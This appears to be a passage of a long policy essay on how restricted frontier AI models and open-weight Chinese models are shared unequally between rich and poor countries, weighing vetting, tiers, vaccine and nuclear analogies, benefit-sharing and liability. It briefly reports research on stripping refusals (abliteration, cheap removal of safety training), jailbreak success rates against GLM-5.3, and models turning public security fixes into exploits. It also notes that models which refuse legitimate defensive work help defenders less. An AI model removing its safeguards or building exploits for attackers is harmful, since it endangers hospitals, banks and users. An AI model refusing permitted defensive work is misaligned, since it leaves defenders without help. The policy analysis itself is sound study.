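A five-month lag matters little for tasks with no opponent, such as translating a letter or reading an X-ray. It matters more for software companies, because a firm in Nairobi may lose a contract to a competitor whose model does the rewriting job better.

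Cyber defenders face the most direct opponents. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next open model, could exploit flaws in Firefox between Mozilla publishing a fix and users receiving it. The model used each fix to identify the flaw and build an attack that could run when someone loaded a web page. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox has around 200 million users.

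An attacker with a weaker model than Mythos can therefore start from the fix before users receive it. Shipping updates faster would remove this opportunity, whether or not a country had access to Mythos.

Open models also help defenders, especially those without vetted access. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers might not get the same performance. A weaker model that will examine suspicious code may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware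 gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face also has far more AI expertise than most hospitals, so its success is weak evidence of what a clinic could do.

### Does a Chinese model create a new dependence?

GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi are all Chinese, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, says Chinese models dominate the open-weight field. Zenobia Chan, writing in The Straits Times in 2026, explains in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* that American chip controls gave Chinese companies stronger reasons to make efficient models, cut prices and release weights. She says governments and companies in Southeast Asia are already combining American and Chinese technology.

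There are few firm figures on the use of Chinese open models in Southeast Asia or Africa. Downloads are a poor guide, since one company may download a model and never use it while another serves a million customers from a single copy, perhaps under its own brand. For Africa, Brookings describes China as the leading exporter of AI technology and says Huawei announced plans in 2023 to invest $430 million in AI infrastructure over five years. This is evidence of commercial influence, but not of how many Africans use models such as DeepSeek or GLM.

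A user's dependence on the developer varies with how they use the model. Someone using a Chinese company's hosted chatbot sends the company their questions and can lose the service, much like a customer of an American company. Someone running the weights on a server in Jakarta avoids both problems but still gets any political censorship the developer trained into the model. Fine-tuning may remove some of it, but only if the user notices it.

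The user in Jakarta also depends on the developer to release the next version. Özcan and colleagues report doubts about whether the Chinese government will keep allowing its companies to release their strongest models. If releases stopped today, with open models four months behind, and closed models kept improving, the lag would reach 16 months after one year and 28 after two. That might be tolerable for translating letters, but not for defending a bank. Chan also warns that a ministry that builds its records system around one model may find it expensive to switch to another. Keeping its own data and test questions would make switching easier, as in the Mombasa example.

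On balance, a downloaded Chinese model leaves a country less dependent than a hosted model from either the United States or China. If Chinese developers stop releasing models, the country still has a working copy while it looks for a replacement.

### The cost in safety

A developer can't watch for misuse, ban users or repair a weak safeguard once people run their own copies of a model. One technique, abliteration, removes a model's refusals by finding and suppressing the internal pattern behind them. An attacker may not need to do this, because versions with the safeguards already removed circulate online, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

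Some open models need little modification. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The study comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI's results on the earlier model make its findings more credible. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

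The harm from open models extends beyond hacking to the children in AI-generated sexual abuse material, who get no benefit from the models being open. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material.

Poorer countries face these harms whether or not they use open models. The attackers in autumn 2026 used cheap open models among other tools, and a hospital in Accra would have been no safer if it had chosen not to install one. The hospital therefore has good reason to take whatever help the same models offer its defenders.

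### Who should be able to download?

Özcan and colleagues doubt that openness is enough, and so does Brookings, for different reasons. The Brookings essay, apparently from early 2025, is about African AI safety researchers. It uses "open-access AI" broadly, to include models that people can only query over the internet. Developers decide what to share and can change their minds, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral did. Sienka Dounia, one such researcher, told Brookings that requests for model access often met with scepticism. Money is also an obstacle. In a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi, 95 per cent had only standard laptops or free cloud tools with tight limits.

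The essay suggests that African researchers pool their equipment and become experts in tests that developers need, such as those in African languages, so they can offer something in exchange for access. This is a sensible plan for a research group, but it requires people with few resources to earn access that researchers at rich universities may get just by asking. The essay is partly out of date because it treats the abandoned Diffusion Rule as a coming obstacle.

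*Beyond the Binary*, from July 2025, focuses more on the risks after a model is downloaded. It proposes tiers of access based on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open to everyone. For a model above a risk threshold, only researchers who passed checks could download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data. Others might run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that keeps the weights hidden.

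This would suit a university in Cape Town with a good reputation and a secure server. It could be much worse for Dounia, since credential checks give developers another reason to refuse her. Özcan and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They ask whether some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access.

Tiers also do little if one capable developer ignores them. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Z.ai did roughly that a year later with GLM-5.3. If only American and European developers adopted tiers, attackers could still download a strong Chinese model, while researchers like Dounia would need permission to study the Western ones.

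## Is it fair to keep dangerous models to a few?

Philosophers distinguish procedural fairness, which concerns who decides, by what rules and with what appeal, from distributive fairness, which concerns who ends up better or worse off. A developer can have good reasons for refusing a researcher like Dounia and still be procedurally unfair to her, for instance by never telling her the rules. Even if it follows published rules exactly, it can leave her far worse off than a colleague at a rich university, which is a problem of distributive fairness.

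Fair rules can still produce unequal results, as *After the Award* (2026) found in programmes that give academics access to AI. Most programmes were explicit about who could apply, although the researchers had expected hidden conditions for admission. The problems arose after the award, because programmes often did not specify who could authorise use by a whole group, how long access lasted or who was responsible for added participants. A university with a procurement office and an AI policy can settle these questions routinely. Elsewhere, the recipient has to find someone with the authority to approve the arrangements while the award runs down.

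Choosing who gets access in private can still benefit people who had no say in the choice. Anthropic chose its first Mythos partners this way, and a shopkeeper in Accra may be safer because of the flaws those partners fixed.

### Three policies compared

The figures below are illustrative. They give the expected harm from AI-assisted attacks in arbitrary points, so a one-in-ten chance of 100 points of harm counts as 10.

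| Policy | Harm in rich countries | Harm in poor countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Narrow vetting | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Wider vetting with some leakage | 26 | 28 | 54 |

Under narrow vetting, most approved users are in rich countries. Poor countries get repairs to shared software, but nobody checks the software that only poor countries use. Wider vetting gives defenders in poor countries the model too, but it also gives thieves more places to steal it from. As a result, attackers sometimes get the model, and harm in rich countries rises.

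Someone who wants the least total harm should choose narrow vetting, which causes 50 points of harm. Giving priority to the worst-off, an idea that the American philosopher John Rawls made famous, favors wider vetting instead. People in poor countries have the least to begin with, and wider vetting causes them 28 points of harm, compared with 40 under narrow vetting. Open release is the worst policy for both groups, so neither principle supports it.

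Other rules fall between these two. Suppose a point of harm in a poor country counts *w* times as much as one in a rich country. Narrow vetting then scores 10 + 40*w* and wider vetting 26 + 28*w*, which are equal when *w* is about 1.33. Anyone who thinks a point of harm matters over a third more in a poor country should prefer wider vetting. That is a moderate view, since losing $100 does more damage to a family that lives on $1,000 a year than to one that lives on $60,000.

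The verdicts also depend on facts:

- Leakage. If better security cut the harm to rich countries under wider vetting from 26 to 20, the total would be 48 and both rules would choose it. If leakage added more than 12 points in poor countries, both would choose narrow vetting.
- Repairs. If the approved few also fixed enough local software to bring the 40 below 28, narrow vetting would win on both counts.
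- Rival models. If attackers can already download something just as good, restriction mainly limits defenders, and open release could become the best policy. The British finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Mythos 5 pushes in this direction for Mythos 5, though not for Anthropic's newer models.
- Population. The points are totals for each group. If they were averages per person, and poor countries had four times as many people, total harm would be 170 under narrow vetting and 138 under wider vetting. Minimising total harm would then favour wider vetting too.

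Nobody has measured any of these quantities well enough to put real numbers in the table. The leakage figure matters most to the argument between Anthropic and its critics, and Anthropic can estimate it better than anyone outside the company.

### The case for restriction, and who profits from it

Apart from its effect on expected harm, restricting access has the advantage that a developer can undo it. A company that starts with 50 users can add more next month, but after a month of general sale it can't take back what attackers have learned. That is a good reason to start with few users when nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

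People who think the whole world has a claim on AI can still accept keeping dangerous models to a few. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. But they allow limits on sharing a technology that can do great harm as well as good, provided people get the benefit in another way, such as through a lower-risk service. By this standard, a bank in Accra has no automatic claim to use Mythos, but it does have a claim to some benefit, and free repairs to its software might be enough.

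The motive for a restriction is harder to judge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the tool secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free.

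The Chamberlens had no safety reason to keep their forceps secret, since a rival surgeon with forceps would have threatened only them. Anthropic does have a safety reason to restrict access, but it also earns money from approved users, as section two described, and scarcity makes a place on its list more valuable. *The gate and the alembic*, a personal blog, argues that the partners received a large competitive advantage along with the model, and that a big company has better lawyers than an independent researcher but not better ethics. Anthropic chose the first partners mainly for the software they maintain, which partly answers the second complaint, but they still gained the advantage.

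Profit alone doesn't explain the restriction, though. Putting Mythos Preview on general sale would probably have brought in more money than 50 users did, especially as they started on free credits. A company that restricted a model purely for safety would also share the repairs freely, publish its criteria and say what would end the restriction. Anthropic has done much of this but hasn't set an end date.

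### When temporary limits last

Anthropic called the April limits temporary, and for most ordinary work they were. But as Leicht predicted, new models arrive with new limits before the old ones have fully lifted. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start by late May. When Anthropic told the US government that it wanted to expand access, officials intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. A bank that gets each new model two months late never catches up, even though it eventually gets them all.

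Hassan Ahmed makes a broader version of this objection in The Diplomatic Insight's *The Structural Exclusion of Global South from AI Governance*. He argues that how companies now build and deploy AI will shape international power for decades. He writes less about restricted models than about data centres, chips and cloud companies, which are much harder to change than a list of approved users.

Restriction could also draw money and attention away from better defences. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may take away from patching and strengthening infrastructure. The hospital in Accra needs its updates whether or not anyone steals Mythos. A government can pay for both, but the delay from a temporary limit is useful only if someone uses it to improve defences.

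### Who may decide, and by what criteria?

Anthropic set the criteria for Glasswing and judged who met them. Suppose it had adopted a good aim, such as helping democracies withstand attack. It would have to decide which countries were democratic enough. It would need policies for an ally whose government had begun jailing journalists and for a country where two rivals both claimed to be president. A powerful autocracy might also threaten a small neighbour until it handed over its access. Foreign ministries argue about such questions for years, and a software company has no mandate to settle them.

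A narrower rule, such as "credible defenders first", has the same problem. An engineer in San Francisco may think the most credible defender is the company that maintains a popular browser, while a citizen of Indonesia might name the national cybersecurity agency. Both answers are reasonable, and choosing between them is a political decision.

*Access to what on whose terms* looks at the companies OpenAI has named as users of its restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber model, including Accenture, IBM, KPMG and CrowdStrike. All are Western consultancies or American security firms. Serianu, a Nairobi company that studies cyber threats across Africa, has to compete for access on terms it had no part in writing. The essay argues that the vetting favours institutions its designers already trust, though it doesn't accuse OpenAI of hostility. Clear rules could have the same effect if they require certificates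 that few African firms have had reason to buy.

Companies have also taken on some responsibility by holding this power. Under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should avoid contributing to abuses and check for harm that their work may cause. That gives Anthropic a reason to refuse a police force that might use a model against dissidents, but it doesn't give a hospital that is refused access a right to an explanation.

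Moving the decision to the US government doesn't solve this, because the June order also cut off foreigners who could neither vote nor easily sue. Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* notes that a foreign government can withdraw access to these models "without recourse". Anthropic at least lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, although it also reviews the second application itself.

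A fairer procedure would have one outside body write the criteria and another hear appeals. This would be slower, and speed matters when defenders' head start may last only months. As a compromise, the developer could choose the first users in an emergency, and an outside body could review its choices soon afterwards. Serianu would still miss the first weeks, but the outside body would have to examine why OpenAI hadn't chosen it.

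### Is access to AI a civil right?

*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that people should have a legal right to use AI, so that companies no longer decide who gets access. One reason is that developers train models on books, research and other material the public produced, so selling the results only to those who can pay turns public knowledge into private advantage. Patents and copyrights already expire, and public libraries already lend books to people who couldn't buy them. Another reason is that AI is becoming necessary for school, work and public services, so people without it will lose opportunities.

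They call the right "intergenerational" because AI uses a lot of energy, and unlimited use today could harm people who are not yet born. To show how demand might grow, they imagine 1.47 billion phone users, each with apps that send 60 AI requests a second at peak times, or 88 billion requests a second. Sixty a second is a lot for one phone, and at one request a minute the total would be about 25 million a second, so this calculation doesn't establish how soon energy will force rationing.

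If rationing comes, Crowcroft and colleagues suggest sharing rules such as max-min fairness, which makes the smallest share as large as possible before increasing any other. Suppose three people want 2, 4 and 10 units of computing and only 10 units are available. Max-min fairness gives them 2, 4 and 4. Dividing the supply in proportion to their requests would give them 1.25, 2.5 and 6.25, which rewards the person who asked for the most.

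The argument works well for ordinary AI but is much weaker for Mythos, because a right to knowledge doesn't usually include a right to tools that can break into other people's banks. It is also unclear who would have to honour the right, since civil rights are mainly claims on one's own government, and Malawi's government can't hand out a model that belongs to a company in San Francisco.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have a better answer to that problem. On one view they discuss, states have the first duty to meet their people's basic needs, but when a state can't, the duty passes to whoever can help. Their goal is also more flexible, because a country could satisfy its people's claim to benefit from AI with a working health service that uses AI, even if few patients use a chatbot.

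They rest this claim on five arguments, which draw on human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where a person is born, humanity's shared stock of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. The human rights argument applies only until people's basic needs are met, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary to meet them. The argument from the luck of birth has no such limit. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country, and neither child did anything to deserve the difference.

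Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, argued that people who merely receive a public benefit don't automatically owe anything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale. They accept that inventors may deserve larger rewards, but reject a right to keep all the benefits. Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share those benefits, though they write in a personal capacity.

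The argument that those who create widespread risks may owe compensation to the people exposed gets only a brief mention, but it may be the most relevant one for people without Mythos. It doesn't depend on generosity or on who wrote the training data. Anthropic could answer that criminals do the harm and that other companies would soon have built a similar model anyway. Factories give similar answers when asked to clean up a river, and such an answer reduces Anthropic's share of the responsibility without necessarily removing it.

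### Access that shrinks as the danger grows

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, offer a rule that would apply to all AI systems. The more capable and dangerous a system is, the fewer people should be able to use it freely. They describe three tiers:

- AI for learning, which anyone could use anonymously and usually download;
- AI for research and development, with registration and stricter checks as capability rises;
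- frontier AI, for vetted organisations and purposes only, with records of use and no public weights.

Four things determine the tier: what the system can do, how independently it acts, how serious a mistake would be in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest score decides:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, purpose and safety)

For example, a school tutor built on a frontier model might score 1 for purpose and 3 for capability, so it would go in the third tier. A developer couldn't avoid the rules by calling a powerful system educational.

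Toh and Jain want independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes to assign the tiers, with an international standards organisation to keep them consistent. That would be clearly better than each company judging its own products. They also have good evidence for keeping the most dangerous weights private. In one experiment they cite, researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for under $200 worth of computing, so tests of the original reveal little about the copies people run.

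The rule may be too strict for ordinary users. Fable 5.2 is a frontier model with added safeguards, and a hospital in Lima can buy it today without vetting. Under the formula, good safeguards can't move a system below the tier set by its capability, so the hospital might have to apply for access. The fixed scale could also become outdated, keeping a model in the top tier after equally capable ones are free to download.

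Toh and Jain say that access to the top tier should depend partly on legitimate need, but their formula scores only the system, so the tax office with unrepaired software and a company that wants a better marketing tool would face the same tier. Since most countries have no safety institute, people abroad would probably set the terms of access for both. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their plan concentrates capability in fewer hands and that structured access for researchers only partly offsets this.

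### How far the vaccine comparison goes

Critics often compare restricted AI with Covid-19 vaccines. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, and Nigeria received its first doses from COVAX, the international sharing scheme, in March 2021. *The Emergency Use Authorization for Intelligence* argues that frontier AI is arriving in the same order, with the Global South last.

The comparison holds for the harm caused by delay. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* simulated the first months of vaccination in 20 lower-income countries. They could have avoided more than half of their deaths by vaccinating people at the same daily rate as some rich countries. Getting the doses they did receive as early as rich countries would have prevented between 6 and 50 per cent of deaths. A few months' delay can matter as much as the total supply, as it did for the tax office in the exposure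 example.

It also seems that donor countries could have shared more vaccines without great harm to themselves. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, which covers 152 countries, estimates that more sharing could have greatly reduced deaths in poorer countries with only limited increases in some donor countries, as long as donors still vaccinated their most vulnerable people in time and kept restrictions such as distancing for longer. The result resembles the wider-vetting row of the table, but the trade-off is better for the donors.

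But giving everyone vaccines is much easier to justify than giving everyone Mythos, because a thief could use Mythos to attack people but couldn't use a vaccine to infect them. Patches are more like vaccines, and they are easier to share. A vaccine dose can go to Lagos or London, but a patch can go to both at almost no cost. So AI companies have a better excuse than vaccine makers for limiting who uses the model, but a worse one for letting patches reach only some people.

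The vaccine debate also produced useful principles for choosing who goes first. Two bioethicists, Ferguson and Caplan, defended a "limited nationalism", which *Global Interdependence, Just Vaccine Allocation, and Compensatory Justice* explains as the view that governments may legitimately put their own people first to some extent but still owe something to everyone else. This view could justify a 30-day American review of a new model, but hardly a permanent American lead.

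The Fair Priority Model, from Emanuel and colleagues, gives priority to preventing the most devastating and irreversible harms, especially early death. Applied to AI, it would put hospitals and water systems ahead of banks, because banks can refund stolen money. *Combatting Covid-19* objects that the proposal, despite its title, barely addressed how to divide doses between countries. An AI version would need to address how to divide access between countries.

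Voluntary sharing of COVID-19 vaccines fell short. COVAX aimed to cover 20 per cent of people and the World Health Organization 40 per cent by the end of 2021, but supply shortfalls left both targets unmet, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022). Those shortfalls mattered because, by the same study's estimate, vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year.

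*Voluntariness or legal obligation?* describes compulsory licences, which let a government authorise production of a patented medicine without the owner's consent. A compulsory licence for Mythos would be useless without the weights, and forcing Anthropic to hand them over would create the leak it fears. A duty to supply repairs would be safer than a duty to share the weights.

### Restraint in exchange for technology

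The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) seems a closer match because nuclear technology is also dangerous in the wrong hands. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members commit to sharing equipment and knowledge, with attention to "the needs of the developing areas of the world" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

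*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers applying this exchange to AI. Kenya, for instance, might promise to protect a restricted model from theft and let inspectors check its security. In return, it would have a right to use the model for defence, whereas today its agencies can only apply for access, with no guarantee of getting it. The countries left out of Glasswing neither made nor received any such promises.

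The promises would be harder to check than promises about uranium, because someone can copy a model's weights without leaving a physical trace. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore proposes an agreement about advanced chips, backed by an international agency. Inspectors can count chips, but counting them wouldn't help once someone had published the weights.

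*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology and finds other differences. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do most of the development, and governments disagree about the dangers. In cybersecurity, peaceful and hostile uses of AI are also harder to separate than nuclear power and nuclear weapons. A country that dislikes the terms can download a Chinese model for free, so the offer has to be worth more than the free models.

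Hatz still sees value in the analogy, including as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China would have similar doubts about an AI agreement that kept the best models in American hands.

The NPT's record should worry poorer countries. To count as a nuclear power under the treaty, a state must have exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. In May 2026 their review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. Disputes over Iran blocked the final text, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. During the talks, negotiators dropped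 a line saying that indefinite extension did not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

A member can leave the treaty with three months' notice, but for most countries that would be a drastic way to protest slow disarmament. An AI agreement could instead expire every few years unless its members renewed it. Kenya could then refuse to renew its promise of restraint if it had not received the technology it was owed.

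## What would spread access and protection more fairly?

A treaty on the nuclear model would take years to negotiate, and both the United States and China would have to want it. Most proposed remedies are smaller. Four questions help compare them: who pays, who decides, what new risk the remedy creates, and why the people who now hold power would agree.

### What Bridgetown agreed

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, held on 23 November 2026, imposed no new legal duties. Global Issues had reported beforehand that the UN expected pledges and calls to action rather than a negotiated text. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026).

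The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, the closest thing to an agreed outcome, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's account of it mentions no amount, donor or deadline. The other proposals came from individual speakers or groups of participants.

| Proposal | Who made it | Status after the summit |
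|---|---|---|
| More investment in the Global South's AI capacity | The Call to Action | Urged |
| Shared regional pools of processors | Participants | Proposed |
| A multilateral AI risk-management framework | António Guterres | He asked governments to finish it within a year |
| A Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | António Guterres | Proposed |
| A buyer's right to shut off a model, and payment for harm | Mia Mottley | Her stated position |
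| Safety principles as a condition of market access | Emmanuel Macron | His stated position; 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the principles |

Guterres wants the framework to include common methods for testing models, basic transparency, independent evaluation of the most advanced systems, and help for countries that can't do these things alone. The framework would be voluntary. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation" but something countries could use to build their own safety systems. A ministry in Malawi could therefore copy a testing method instead of developing its own, but it couldn't force a developer to provide a model for testing.

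Powerful states can accept such a framework because it requires little of them, but for the same reason it would give poorer countries little leverage. The most useful part might be Guterres's request for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. If Kenya reported that a chatbot had told mothers the wrong dose of a medicine in Kiswahili, Tanzania could check the same product the next day. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the one-year deadline.

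### Pools of processors and a global fund

A regional pool would let several countries share graphics processors that none of them could use fully alone. If ten countries shared 100 processors that ran 80 per cent of the time, they would have about 700,000 processor-hours a year. The maternity hospital in Mombasa needed 60 processor-hours to adapt its small model, so the pool could support more than 11,000 projects of that size. Renting the same number of hours at the price the hospital paid would cost about $12 million. A pool of this size could support a lot of adapting and testing, but it would be far too small to train a frontier model.

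Deciding who gets the processors first is harder. If the pool is in one country, that country's government could give its own ministries priority in a crisis. Duke Deep Tech, a university programme, argues that shared computing protects countries' independence only if its governance is transparent and legitimate. Publishing a quota for each member would be a reasonable start.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises a different concern, that spreading computing power to many states could make it harder to coordinate on responsible use. This concern matters for clusters large enough to train dangerous systems, but it is a weak objection to using 100 processors to fine-tune maternity chatbots.

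Wider access also requires money for chips, which Guterres's proposed fund might provide. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests raising money through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, with the Global Environment Facility as a model. Developing countries would get steadier funding for research, infrastructure and public data than their own budgets allow.

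McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that such a fund could deepen the dependence it is meant to remedy. The dominant technology companies may provide much of the help as computing time, models and training, which could tie ministries to those suppliers. McNeil adds that even a locally owned data centre may run on Nvidia chips, Amazon or Microsoft cloud services and OpenAI models.

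This objection is strong against gifts in kind but much weaker against cash. A fund could refuse computing credits that work with only one supplier, and it could pay first for things a country keeps when it changes suppliers, such as test questions in its own languages. McNeil wants the UN to consider redistributing control over the infrastructure, but he accepts that the UN cannot pass binding rules to do so, and he doesn't say who else would.

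Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in a video message to the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread needed to speed up, especially in the Global South. Microsoft would sell more cloud services if that happened. He could still be right about some tools, such as those that read medical scans, but faster adoption would also spread models whose safeguards are weak in the local language.

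### The Oxford framework

Benefit-sharing means passing AI's gains, technology or capacity to countries that did not develop it. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities, which people usually discuss separately.

Combining money, technology transfer and restriction matters because each is flawed on its own. Money alone leaves a country dependent on foreign systems. Unlimited technology transfer would give more people access to attack tools, and restriction alone gives those excluded nothing in return. With all three, Ghana's grid operator might get trained staff, a share of AI revenue and a capable ordinary model, while the weights of a Mythos-class model stayed restricted.

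The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) describes some mechanisms from a workshop. One is a public AI infrastructure, modeled on India's digital payments system, that would offer partner countries datasets, open-weight models and computing credits. Another is a review, led by people from developing countries, of the benefits and harms that AI systems have caused there after release. A third is coalitions of countries that share a need, such as cloud access or a reliable power grid, whichever bloc they belong to.

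It also proposed patent pools, in which owners license their patents together on agreed terms. Pools helped poorer countries get medicines, because a manufacturer with a licence can often work out how to make a drug. They would probably do less for frontier AI, because much of a model's value lies in its weights and in training methods that its developer keeps secret, and a patent licence provides neither.

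*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. Cash is the most flexible, since recipients can spend it on whatever they lack, such as electricity.

Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, and would do so before earning those profits, when the promise still costs them little. OpenAI began with a similar cap on investors' returns, but by January 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop it to attract investors. A government could instead tax AI profits and raise its aid budget, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

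A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to people abroad. The fund would grow as the companies did, so it would have the most to pay out when AI was causing the most disruption. It wouldn't depend on a chief executive's generosity, at least for companies that sell shares to the public. But someone would have to provide the initial money, and the shares could lose value.

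AI companies could spread access more fairly by charging less in poorer countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was at least 21 per cent of average income in the countries the World Bank classed as low-income. Companies such as Netflix already charge less in poorer countries because lower prices bring in customers who would otherwise pay nothing. AI companies are less able to cut prices because every answer uses computing time. Customers in rich countries could also use a virtual private network to get the lower price.

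Dennis and colleagues suggest that powerful states could share the benefits of AI to win customers for their companies, gain support for their export controls, and persuade other countries to follow safety rules. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that sharing benefits would serve the strategic interests of the United States in particular. It distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, and the benefits it discusses include money and monitored access to private models.

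That distinction makes the deal more acceptable to the US government but less attractive to recipients such as Kenya, because a country that relies on monitored access can lose it after casting a UN vote the provider dislikes. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among five main objections to benefit-sharing, along with the possibilities that the market will spread AI anyway, that nobody will agree, that sharing will increase risks, and that rivalry will limit what states offer.

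The Oxford framework's third part carries a similar risk. A government that decides alone which capabilities are too dangerous to share can label almost anything dangerous and transfer little of value. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international body that could acquire or develop models and distribute them at fair prices, which would give its members some say in what is shared. But developing a frontier model would be enormously expensive, and if the body bought access from American companies instead, an order like the one in June could cut off all its members at once.

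### Access for national response teams

Vetted access for national cyber response teams is a much narrower remedy, with a reported precedent in India.

The cost of using the model wouldn't be the obstacle. A team running ten large jobs a week at Mythos Preview's prices would spend $19,500 a year. Low-income countries have six incident response teams in total, compared with 500 in high-income countries, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited before the summit. Supplying all six for a year would cost $117,000, about a tenth of one per cent of the credits Anthropic promised its first Mythos partners.

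The same figures show why access alone would do little, because most of these countries have no team to use it. If a new team had five people earning $15,000 a year each, its wages would total $75,000, nearly four times the cost of the model. Twenty such teams with access would cost about $1.9 million a year, before equipment and training. That would be a small expense for a global fund, and possibly one of the best uses of its money.

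The new risks are that a government might use its team's access against dissidents or a neighbouring country, and that a thief might steal a login from a poorly protected office. Starting with Anthropic's lowest tier, which doesn't include writing attack code, would limit both. A regional team could serve small countries by running the model from one secure office and sending them fixes, much as approved security firms already do for clients.

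Anthropic and the US government would still decide who gets the looser tiers. They have some selfish reasons to grant access, since attackers can use badly defended networks to reach targets elsewhere, and a team in West Africa may see a new kind of malware before anyone in the United States does. Promising existing members that they will keep their access when a new model comes out would also spare them a wait like the one Europe's cybersecurity agency had.

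### Liability and the off switch

Mottley's position on payment for harm is appealing because the developer, which can make its agent safer, would pay for the harm caused by failing to do so. In July, Guterres had likewise paired assigning responsibility with shared testing, saying that with both in place "safety travels with the technology", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

To get compensation, a bank in Barbados hacked by an AI agent would first have to find out whose agent it was, which may require logs that only the developer holds. It would then need a court with power over the developer. If a court in Bridgetown awarded $10 million against an American developer with no property in Barbados, the bank would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

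A developer can leave the Barbadian market to avoid local rules on sales, but its agent can still reach a Barbadian bank over the internet. Developers therefore have to be liable to victims in any country, even one where they sell nothing, and this works best if the developer's own country enforces it. American lawmakers have little reason to give foreigners a right to compensation without getting something in return, but they might accept a treaty that also let American victims recover money from foreign developers.

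Liability would also not cover many attacks. If a criminal runs downloaded weights on a private server, there may be no developer the bank can fairly blame. Making everyone who releases weights pay for every later misuse would cover those attacks, but it could end the free releases that the Mombasa hospital depends on.

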